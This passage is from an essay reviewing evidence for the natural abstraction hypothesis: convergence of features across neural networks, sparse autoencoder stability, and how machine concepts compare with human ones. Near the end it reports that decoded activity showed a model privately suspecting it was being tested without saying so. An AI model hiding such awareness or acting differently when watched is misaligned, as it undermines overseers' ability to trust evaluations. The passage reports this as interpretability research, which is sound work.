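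The networks converted each member into a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponded to combining the members. On a clock, hour k can become a rotation by 30k degrees. Multiplying the matrices for a and b adds the two angles, and the network then gives each possible answer c a score of 2 cos(30°(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. Rotations by 150k degrees also work, because every hour still gets its own angle. A rotation's frequency is the number of times its angle goes round the circle as k goes from 0 to 12, which is once for 30k degrees and five times for 150k degrees. Every finite group has a limited list of basic sets of matrices like these, and a network can use several at once.

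Chughtai and colleagues found this method in networks with different designs, groups and random starting values. But the networks differed in which sets of matrices they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them. One network that learned to combine card rearrangements used only two of the six nontrivial sets. It learned the simpler one, which records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even, after about 250 passes through the training data, and the other after about 50,000. The researchers concluded that "weak universality" holds, since all the networks follow the same principles, but "strong universality" does not, since one network's features can't be predicted from another's.

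This result fits Wentworth's view better than it may seem to, because he expects minds to choose from a common list, and here mathematicians can write out the list before anyone trains a network. The frequencies are also discrete, but the axes within each one aren't fixed, because a network can rotate the cosine and sine of an angle into two other numbers without losing information. However, the networks don't all learn the same items from the list.

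Other researchers then reported methods that looked entirely different. Some networks that learned clock addition added the two angles, others averaged the two points on the circle, and one network could do both. One group examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues, and found that the networks sorted the rearrangements into classes called cosets instead of multiplying matrices.

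McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the different methods for clock addition are versions of one algorithm, and that this algorithm is also consistent with the cosets. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If dividing by 7 leaves 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If dividing by 13 leaves 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each neuron responds to an approximate version of such a list, containing answers that are close together when the numbers are arranged round a circle at the neuron's frequency. Neurons with several different frequencies together narrow the possibilities to one answer.

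McCracken and colleagues also explain why networks can differ so much in their frequencies. A "clock" with 113 hours has 56 frequencies to choose from. By their theorem, six frequencies picked at random have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a score that beats every wrong answer by more than a tenth of the maximum. Two networks that each picked six at random would have none in common about half the time. As the theorem predicts, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew only with the logarithm of the number of hours. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs, however, learned every frequency, and adding a layer or making the inputs trainable reduced the number to a few.

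So whether these networks converge depends on how closely we look. A loose enough description would fit any two successful networks, but the one these networks share excludes some, such as a network that had memorised the table of answers. Even so, someone who had found frequency 5 in one network couldn't count on finding it in another, and alignment researchers would need to find a concept at that level of detail.

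Clock addition may be an unusually hard case for convergence. When the number of hours is prime, relabelling the hours can turn any frequency into any other without changing the addition table, so no frequency suits the task better than another. Most real features are not interchangeable like this. But the networks also differed in which sets of matrices they used for card rearrangements, and those sets are not interchangeable either.

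### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can work out a whole language model by hand like this, and its neurons are hard to compare because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. The usual tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder. It has a dictionary of directions, typically many more than the network has coordinates, and approximates each pattern of activity h as a sum of a few of them:

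h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F.

Here e₁ to e_F are the directions, b is a constant, and each z is the strength of one feature. Strengths can't be negative and are usually zero. An encoder calculates them from h. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce the squared error of the approximation, while either penalising active features or keeping only the k strongest. For example, a dictionary for the small language model GPT-2 might have 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

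Sparsity could help to distinguish speed ω and temperature T from their mixtures. Suppose most gears are at rest and at room temperature, a few are spinning, and a few others are hot. If we measure speed from rest and temperature from room temperature, nearly all the gears lie on two lines, one for each quantity. A dictionary with a direction along each line needs only one active feature to describe a spinning or hot gear, while a dictionary of mixtures needs two. This advantage disappears if speed and temperature both vary from gear to gear.

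Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the dictionaries of different language models. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other that was most often active on the same words. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well linear maps could line up the directions of the paired features. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. For 24 pairs of features about emotions in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features about countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that could have been due to chance.

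These scores usually cover only about 20% of the feature pairs. The researchers discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. The main comparisons were also between models of the same family, which probably shared much of their training data. Because a linear map can mix features freely, a high score shows that the two sets of features have similar internal relations, but not that each feature has an exact counterpart. Lan and colleagues suggest that the unmatched features could be real differences between models or a limitation of sparse autoencoders.

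### One network, many dictionaries

Researchers can separate these two possibilities by training several sparse autoencoders on a single network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. When they compared nine of these Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

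Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. Yet the other dictionary had no counterpart. Finding a feature in one language model but not in another therefore does not show that the second model lacks the concept, because a second dictionary for the first model could have lacked the feature too. For this reason, the low share of matches that Lan and colleagues kept is weak evidence against convergence.

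The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the features form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. They moved features from larger dictionaries of GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some features made the smaller dictionary more accurate because they added information it lacked. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary of 768 had no counterpart. Other features repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, often in finer detail. Researchers call this feature splitting.

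Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination and describe the blue square with one active feature, so training for sparsity favours the combined features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. On average it used four parts per feature, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

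Feature splitting alone isn't evidence against discreteness. "Scientist" and "Einstein" could both be natural abstractions, just as a program could reasonably find either two rows or six clumps on Wentworth's page. But if the finer features are natural abstractions too, dictionaries that split a concept should split it in the same places, and the differences between dictionaries trained from different random starts suggest that they often don't.

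### Is it the network or the tool?

These results may mean that the network has no canonical units, in which case any list of features depends partly on the researcher's choices, or that it has them and sparse autoencoders fail to find them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. In their blue square example, the network has six clear units and training for sparsity hides them, which favours the second explanation.

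Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. This is more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the network is different and partly because the test compares only decoder directions.

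Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The ratio was meant to allow for how rarely unstable features are active. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader groups of meanings. If a language model has natural abstractions, we would expect most of them to be among the stable features.

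The unstable features seldom reappeared individually, but together they occupied nearly the same region of the network's space in every run. To see how this could happen, the researchers created artificial data from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but not the 20 features in it, and a direction they assigned to one of these reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Unstable results therefore don't settle whether a network has definite units. The 20 features were real, but a plane with no preferred directions would give much the same result.

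The stability of a feature depends on the type of sparse autoencoder as well as the network. An older type, which penalises active features instead of keeping a fixed number, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but its reconstructions were less accurate. So agreement between runs could come partly from the training method. But when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the remaining features still scored well. The stable features of the trained model therefore seem to reflect something it learned. They come from only one network, though, so this doesn't show that another network would learn them too.

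### Features on curves and surfaces

A network may also have definite units that are not single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. The days of the week lie on a loop. Colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running round it and lightness along it, and years, ages and temperatures also form smooth shapes. When the researchers gradually moved the model's activity from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly, so the model uses the shape to produce its answers.

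A curve like this could make dictionaries unstable even if every network had the same curve. Suppose the days lie on a circle in a plane. Feature strengths can't be negative, but three directions 120 degrees apart are still enough to reconstruct every point on the circle. A second run might find three directions rotated by 60 degrees from the first three. Both dictionaries would reconstruct the circle perfectly, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one and a feature in the other would be 0.5. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, so the two runs would be counted as sharing no features.

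In Llama, the sparse autoencoders covered each curve with many overlapping features, more than they needed to span it, and most of these responded to a single stretch of the curve. Some features for calendar years responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade, so it would be hard to tell from one such feature that it was part of a timeline.

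Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, the groups corresponded to the shapes. In Llama, they found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one that nobody had looked for, about uncertainty in scientific measurements. This is some evidence that whole quantities are distinct even when the features that cover them are not. But a grouping method may return groups even if there are no real gaps between them, and the researchers warn that features with several roles blur the divisions.

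Discreteness concerns which quantities a mind tracks, so a continuous quantity such as position is compatible with it. Position is one abstraction with many values, like the gear's speed. A continuum between the quantities themselves would be evidence against discreteness, as when a mind could track any mixture of speed and temperature. Colour is a mixed case, because its surface may be a single natural abstraction, but one network could describe it by hue and lightness and another by amounts of red, green and blue. Words like "blue" and "warm", which name a region of a continuous quantity, are harder to defend as discrete because their boundaries can shift.

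Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, describe another way in which one feature can turn gradually into two. They studied networks that learn about shapes and colours, and compared the direction from circle to square among red objects with the same direction among blue ones. If the cosine similarity α between them is 1, the network has a single feature for shape. If it is 0, it has two unrelated ones. For a simple linear network, they proved that training ends at

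α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x measures how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they depend on shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the outputs the network has to produce. If both are 0.04, α is 0.92, and if both are 0.25, it is 0.6.

Slightly different data or goals therefore lead to a slightly different α, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The discreteness claim rules out this kind of smooth change. The theorem covers only a very simple network with two concepts, but α also levelled off well below 1 in an experiment with a deep image network. However, the formula gives α = 1 whenever the inputs or the required outputs treat shape and colour as separate properties, as the outputs do in ordinary classification tasks with a separate label for each. In those tasks, the network learns one feature for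 shape because the people who wrote the labels had already separated it from colour.

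## How far learned concepts match human ones

Agreement between networks does not settle the human-compatibility claim or the learnability claim. The first says that most everyday concepts are natural abstractions, and the second says that a general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction it needs. Comparisons among people are a useful place to start, because a concept that varies between cultures is unlikely to be one that every mind would have to learn from the world.

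### Learning a word from a few examples

In 2007 the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum taught adults and young children made-up names for things. Learners who saw one Dalmatian with a new name often applied the name to other dogs. Those who saw three Dalmatians with that name mostly kept it for Dalmatians, while those who saw three different breeds applied it to dogs in general.

Three examples make such a difference because they would rarely all be Dalmatians if the word meant "dog". If one dog in 20 is a Dalmatian, three dogs chosen at random will all be Dalmatians only once in 8,000 times. Suppose a learner starts out thinking "dog" is 40 times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian". After seeing one Dalmatian, the learner would still favour "dog" by two to one, but after three would favour "Dalmatian" by 200 to one.

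Learning is this fast only if the learner ignores meanings like "Dalmatians and teapots". Xu and Tenenbaum took the possible meanings for their model from adults' ratings of how similar the objects were, so their results can't show whether the world or the human brain determines which meanings a learner considers. Language may also play a part. In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues taught toddlers names for groups of objects with the same shape. The toddlers began to apply new names to objects of the same shape, and then learned other nouns faster at home. All these learners were human, so the experiments provide little evidence about which meanings a different kind of mind would consider.

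### Names for colours

Colour is a harder case for the human-compatibility claim, because some languages have only a few basic colour words while English has eleven. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, asked whether these different vocabularies are all good solutions to the same problem. In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred impression M of a colour U and says a word W, from which a listener tries to recover the colour. The vocabulary's complexity is the mutual information I(M; W), and its accuracy is I(W; U). The best vocabulary minimises

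I(M; W) − β I(W; U),

where β sets how much accuracy matters.

If eight shades come up equally often, two words that cover four shades each have a complexity of one bit, while one word for each shade takes three bits. But neighbouring shades are easy to confuse, so the extra words add less accuracy than complexity. When β is 1 or less, one word covering all the colours is as good as any other vocabulary. As β rises above 1, the best vocabulary gains words.

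The researchers compared this limit with how speakers of American English and of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. All the languages came close to the limit, with values of β only slightly above 1. To check that the test wasn't too easy, they made 39 variants of each language by shifting its categories around the circle of hues. For 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary was better than every variant. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated the main result with a new implementation and found that languages cluster towards the simpler end of the limit.

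These results count against a single natural set of colour words, because the limit is a curve and a language with four words can be as close to it as one with eleven. Wentworth can accept this, since he expects minds to choose from a list and has said that people may use finer or coarser abstractions of the same thing, such as snow. The curve gives mixed support to the discreteness claim. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), a shorter paper by the same team, describes how the number of distinguishable categories changes at particular values of β. Discreteness predicts this kind of jump, but between the jumps the best categories change smoothly, and their edges are soft at every point on the curve.

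The positions of the categories also depend on human eyes. If every hue were equally common and equally easy to distinguish from its neighbours, shifting a vocabulary around the hue circle would not change its efficiency. Real vocabularies are more efficient than their shifted variants because the colour space is uneven. The study takes that unevenness from a standard model of human vision and from estimates, derived from the naming data, of how often people need to refer to each colour. Honeybees see ultraviolet but not red, so an efficient set of categories for them would be different. The study helps to explain why unrelated human languages have similar colour words, but it gives no reason to expect a mind with other senses to have the category "blue".

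Other work suggests that this efficiency doesn't require a human brain. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had pairs of networks play a game that required telling colours apart. The networks developed vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, and this depended on communicating in separate symbols. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that networks developed human-like systems more clearly when they both communicated and passed their language to new learners than when they did only one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that language models' colour terms are near the same limit, as are human names for containers and animals. *Computational Explanations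 of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications of the method to pronouns, words like "this" and "that", and tense. These studies repeatedly find a common trade-off with many good solutions.

Even speakers of one language can divide colours differently. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* describes a test in which speakers of Hadzane, a language of Tanzania, named 23 coloured tiles. The average person had names for only about half of them, and the average tile received eight different names. Yet when one person used the same word for several tiles, those tiles fell within a single category common to the world's languages 74% of the time. Small groups of tiles can do this by chance, so the figure is weaker evidence for shared categories than it seems. Still, it is consistent with people using different subsets of a shared set of categories, with no one person using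 them all.

### Which object is the odd one out

Researchers often compare people with machines by asking both which of three objects is least like the other two. The third object changes which properties of the other two matter. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine.

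In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models that are now old 4.7 million of these questions, which covered 1,854 objects and had already been answered by people. ChatGPT-3.5 received names and short descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. To find a simple explanation of each set of answers, the researchers gave every object a score of zero or more on each of 66 dimensions and counted two objects as similar if they had high scores on the same dimensions. Nobody specified in advance what the dimensions should stand for.

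Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and some, including those for animals, food and electronics, were much the same for people and both models. The researchers counted 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by all three, using a correlation of 0.2 as the threshold. At that level, one dimension accounts for only 4% of the variance in the other. Such a correlation would rarely arise by chance across 1,854 objects, but it is a weak standard for calling two concepts the same. At a threshold of 0.4, or 16% of the variance, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one.

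Some dimensions did not match. People had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, while the models had separate ones for livestock, headwear and frozen treats. Gemini split the human dimension for fluids into one for containers and one for fluids, and combined animals and disgusting things into a dimension for insects. These differences resemble the splitting and merging that researchers find in sparse autoencoders, and they make it harder to argue that the 66 human dimensions are the natural units.

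The lack of a dimension for red doesn't show that a model has no concept of red. The question leaves open what kind of similarity counts, so the dimensions show which kinds a model uses by default. The descriptions given to ChatGPT also left out most visual details, but Gemini saw the pictures and still had no dimension for any particular colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a related gap across about 4,400 words. Models trained without images or other sensory data matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on features related to them.

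How well a model matches people also depends on how researchers test it. In the open model Qwen2-VL, Du and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between similarities based on the model's answers and similarities based on its internal activity. The answers correlated with human judgements at 0.70, and the internal activity at 0.42. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found a similar inconsistency between tasks. Similarities based on the features a language model listed for each object explained 78% of the variance in the structure of people's odd-one-out choices, while the model's direct ratings of similarity explained 14%. People's own answers were consistent across these tasks. The language model in that study is old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a single test is still a poor basis for saying that a model has the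 human concept.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates this limit at about 68% for the odd-one-out choices, where guessing would give 33%. Predictions from the internal activity of Llama 3 70B were well above chance but did not reach the limit.

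### Typical and untypical members

Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Psychologists call this typicality, and it allows a finer comparison between human and learned concepts than category membership alone. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s studies of human judgement.

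The researchers first sorted each model's representations into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1, the groups typically scored about 0.55 in the best layer. The researchers then compared how close an item was to its category inside a model, such as "robin" to "bird", with how typical of the category people considered it. For most models the rank correlation was below 0.2, though it was 0.38 for BERT, a much smaller and older model. The layers that separated the categories best tended to match people's typicality judgments less well.

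The human-compatibility claim depends more on shared broad categories than on shared typicality judgments. A system could have a useful concept of a bird even if it didn't treat robins as more typical birds than penguins. The measurement may also fail to capture what a model has learned, because it uses the closeness of two words to estimate typicality, and "robin" could be close to "bird" for other reasons. Still, typicality affects how people extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, so two minds that agree on every ordinary bird could disagree about an unusual one.

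Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, which seems to contradict the finding that human colour words are nearly optimal. Most of the conflict comes from how they score efficiency. They measure the spread of items within a category by their distances inside a model, and the method that forms the model's groups searches for a small spread in that same space, so the human categories had almost no chance of scoring better. Zaslavsky and colleagues used distances based on human vision, which gave human vocabularies a fairer test. How efficient people's categories look therefore depends heavily on whether researchers base similarity on a model or on human perception.

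### Why human text weakens the evidence

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so any good model of that text would have to keep track of the categories in it, whether or not those categories were natural abstractions. This is similar to the earlier question of whether shared data could explain why networks resemble each other, except that here the data was written by humans, whose concepts are being compared with the networks' concepts.

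Shani and colleagues found that Word2Vec and GloVe, two simple methods from the 2010s that represent words by the words that appear near them, recovered the human categories nearly as well as modern language models. If the words that occur near "robin" and "sparrow" are enough to group them, finding that group in a large language model is weak evidence of how a mind that had only seen birds would divide them up. The finding may even be compatible with the categories being human inventions, because a model that learns from people would pick those up too.

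A match with human text is useful to researchers who only want to find the concept "tree" inside a language model, because it doesn't matter to them whether the concept came from trees or from people's descriptions of them. But it is weak evidence that "tree" is a natural concept, or that a system trained differently would have the same one.

### Comparisons with the brain

Vision models that learn without captions or labels avoid part of this problem. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of one such model, DINOv3, that differed in size, amount of training and kind of training images. They compared each version with recordings of brain activity from people looking at photographs. To do this, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the brain activity from the model's activity,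 then measured the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity for images not used in the fitting.

Averaged over the brain, the correlation rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. It reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point, where the model explained about 20% of the variance. These numbers are low partly because brain recordings are noisy and many regions respond to more than pictures. Model size mattered less than training, since the largest of four models of different sizes scored only about 11% higher than the smallest with around 50 times as many parameters.

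The models' similarity to brain areas that process simple visual features rose early in training, and their similarity to areas at the front of the brain rose later. The areas that the models took longest to resemble were also the ones that expand most between infancy and adulthood. This suggests that some visual features are easy for both models and people to learn, while others take both more experience.

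Raugel and colleagues' comparison of image types is the most directly relevant to natural abstractions. They trained three copies of a model on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the human brain during training, even though the brain did not evolve to recognise cells under a microscope. Edges and textures occur in all these images, so they are plausible examples of what the three models had in common and good candidates for natural abstractions.

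But the model trained on ordinary photographs was the most similar to the brain in nearly every region, including the earliest visual area, so experience shapes even fairly basic features. That is consistent with Wentworth's condition that the minds share mostly the same environment. It also limits what the result can show about everyday concepts, because people had chosen what appeared in the photographs, which came from places like Instagram and street-level mapping. As with the linear maps between language models' features, a good fit doesn't show that model and brain divide their information into the same concepts.

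### Chess without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, so any concepts it shares with human players can't have come from human writing. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested for such concepts. They took numerical scores for ideas like material advantage and king safety from a conventional chess program, then tried to predict these scores from AlphaZero's internal activity with simple linear formulas. For many of the ideas, the predictions improved greatly as AlphaZero trained.

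The chess result is better evidence for shared concepts than anything from a language model, though it concerns a small and unusual domain. The rules of chess are the same for people and machines, and they make some information, such as who has more pieces, useful to any strong player. The result supports the human-compatibility claim for chess concepts of that kind, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim for concepts like "chair" or "promise", for which nobody can write down the rules.

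In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched for directions in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones it had considered. To remove directions that were probably meaningless, they tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, and kept it only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also favoured concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

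Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. They had learned from a few examples, without a verbal definition of the concepts, much as children learn words.

This study is the most direct evidence so far for the learnability claim. It suggests that people with enough background and a reason to learn can pick up at least some concepts from a superhuman system. But the sample was tiny, and without a comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or just got used to the style of the test. They also saw only concepts that another network had managed to learn from examples, while the learnability claim covers every natural abstraction. A better test would look for concepts that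 weak networks learn easily but grandmasters still can't learn after long study. Finding many of these would be strong evidence against the claim, unless the concepts were simply too large for human memory.

### Turning internal activity into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method for describing a language model's internal activity in English. The method starts with two copies of the model. One copy receives a pattern of activity from the original model and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activity.

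In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. In about half the attempts, the model then ended the couplet with words such as "mouse" or "house". So the English description had some connection with what the model was going to write, although some of the altered verses made little sense.

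The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby points in the text were more reliable. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers also warn that the describing model might infer things that aren't in the activity, and that it may be unable to put some information into words.

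Being able to turn a network's activity into English and back into activity doesn't prove that the network thinks in human concepts, because the training doesn't reward English that people can understand. Before this training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and this alone recovered 30–40% of the variance. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't require readable concepts, and the readability came at least partly from the preparation.

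The researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. These changes should have ruined the descriptions if they were a secret code that only looked like English. Much of what they convey must therefore be in their ordinary meaning, which is good evidence that people have words for a large part of what these models represent.

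The remaining 20–40% of the variance could contain concepts for which people have no words, but it could also be detail that didn't fit into a description of a few hundred words or that the training failed to capture. In any case, the models learned from human text, so they would be expected to represent things that people have words for. AlphaZero would be a harder test, but it has no knowledge of English for the training to build on.

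### Human values and the things people value

Alignment researchers most want to know whether machines will share the concepts that matter to human values. In his 2020 post *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth asks whether human values are a natural abstraction. He argues that they could be, even though evolution put them together from a great many accidents, because evolution produced trees the same way and "tree" is still a useful summary of them.

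The post gave a probability of about 70%, which readers took to be about human values. Wentworth later explained that he meant the narrower claim that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the inputs to human values (the things people care about) are natural abstractions. He has since raised the probability to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural, and says the main argument against their being natural is how widely they differ between distant cultures.

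People can share a concept but have different values. If one person wants to cut down a forest and another wants to protect it, both people's values depend on the concept "forest". They could hardly argue about it if they didn't agree on what the forest is.

Knowing the inputs to human values still leaves a huge number of possible values. Suppose that only ten yes-or-no facts about the world matter to people, and that all ten are natural abstractions. These facts allow 1,024 different situations, which can be ranked from best to worst in more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ ways. Most of these rankings would be absurd, and people's real preferences have some structure, but that structure has to come from facts about people because the ten facts don't supply it.

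Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects machine and human concepts to match in some areas and not in others. It wouldn't surprise him if an AI system had distinct thoughts about electrons, because electrons are part of the world that any good predictor has to deal with. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and much less on those that depend on a mind's own workings. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand", which people judge partly by how much effort something takes them. A system without anything like effort may have no such concept. He thinks that human values, and the idea of a system that willingly accepts correction, are full of concepts like this.

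Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree less than it may seem, since both expect machines to have concepts of ordinary physical things and Wentworth makes no firm claim about values. They could still disagree about how many of the things people care about are ordinary physical things. People care about forests, but also about friendship, fairness and being understood, which are at least partly about minds. Wentworth's 85% requires most of these to be natural too.

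Existing experiments provide little evidence on this. The odd-one-out studies use objects such as tomatoes and tables, and the typicality tests use categories such as birds and furniture, so they mostly cover the concepts on which the two men agree. A finding from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is more relevant. Their English descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't write this. Such indications became more common when the researchers pushed its internal activity towards that suspicion, and tended to become less common when they made the tests more realistic. The suspicion is partly a concept about the system's own situation, and people could read it in the descriptions.

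But Claude had learned from a huge amount of human writing, including writing about tests and AI systems, so Yudkowsky would have little reason to be surprised. To test his prediction, researchers would need a system that learned to act in a complicated world without human text. They could then check whether it had formed anything like the idea that one problem is easier than another.
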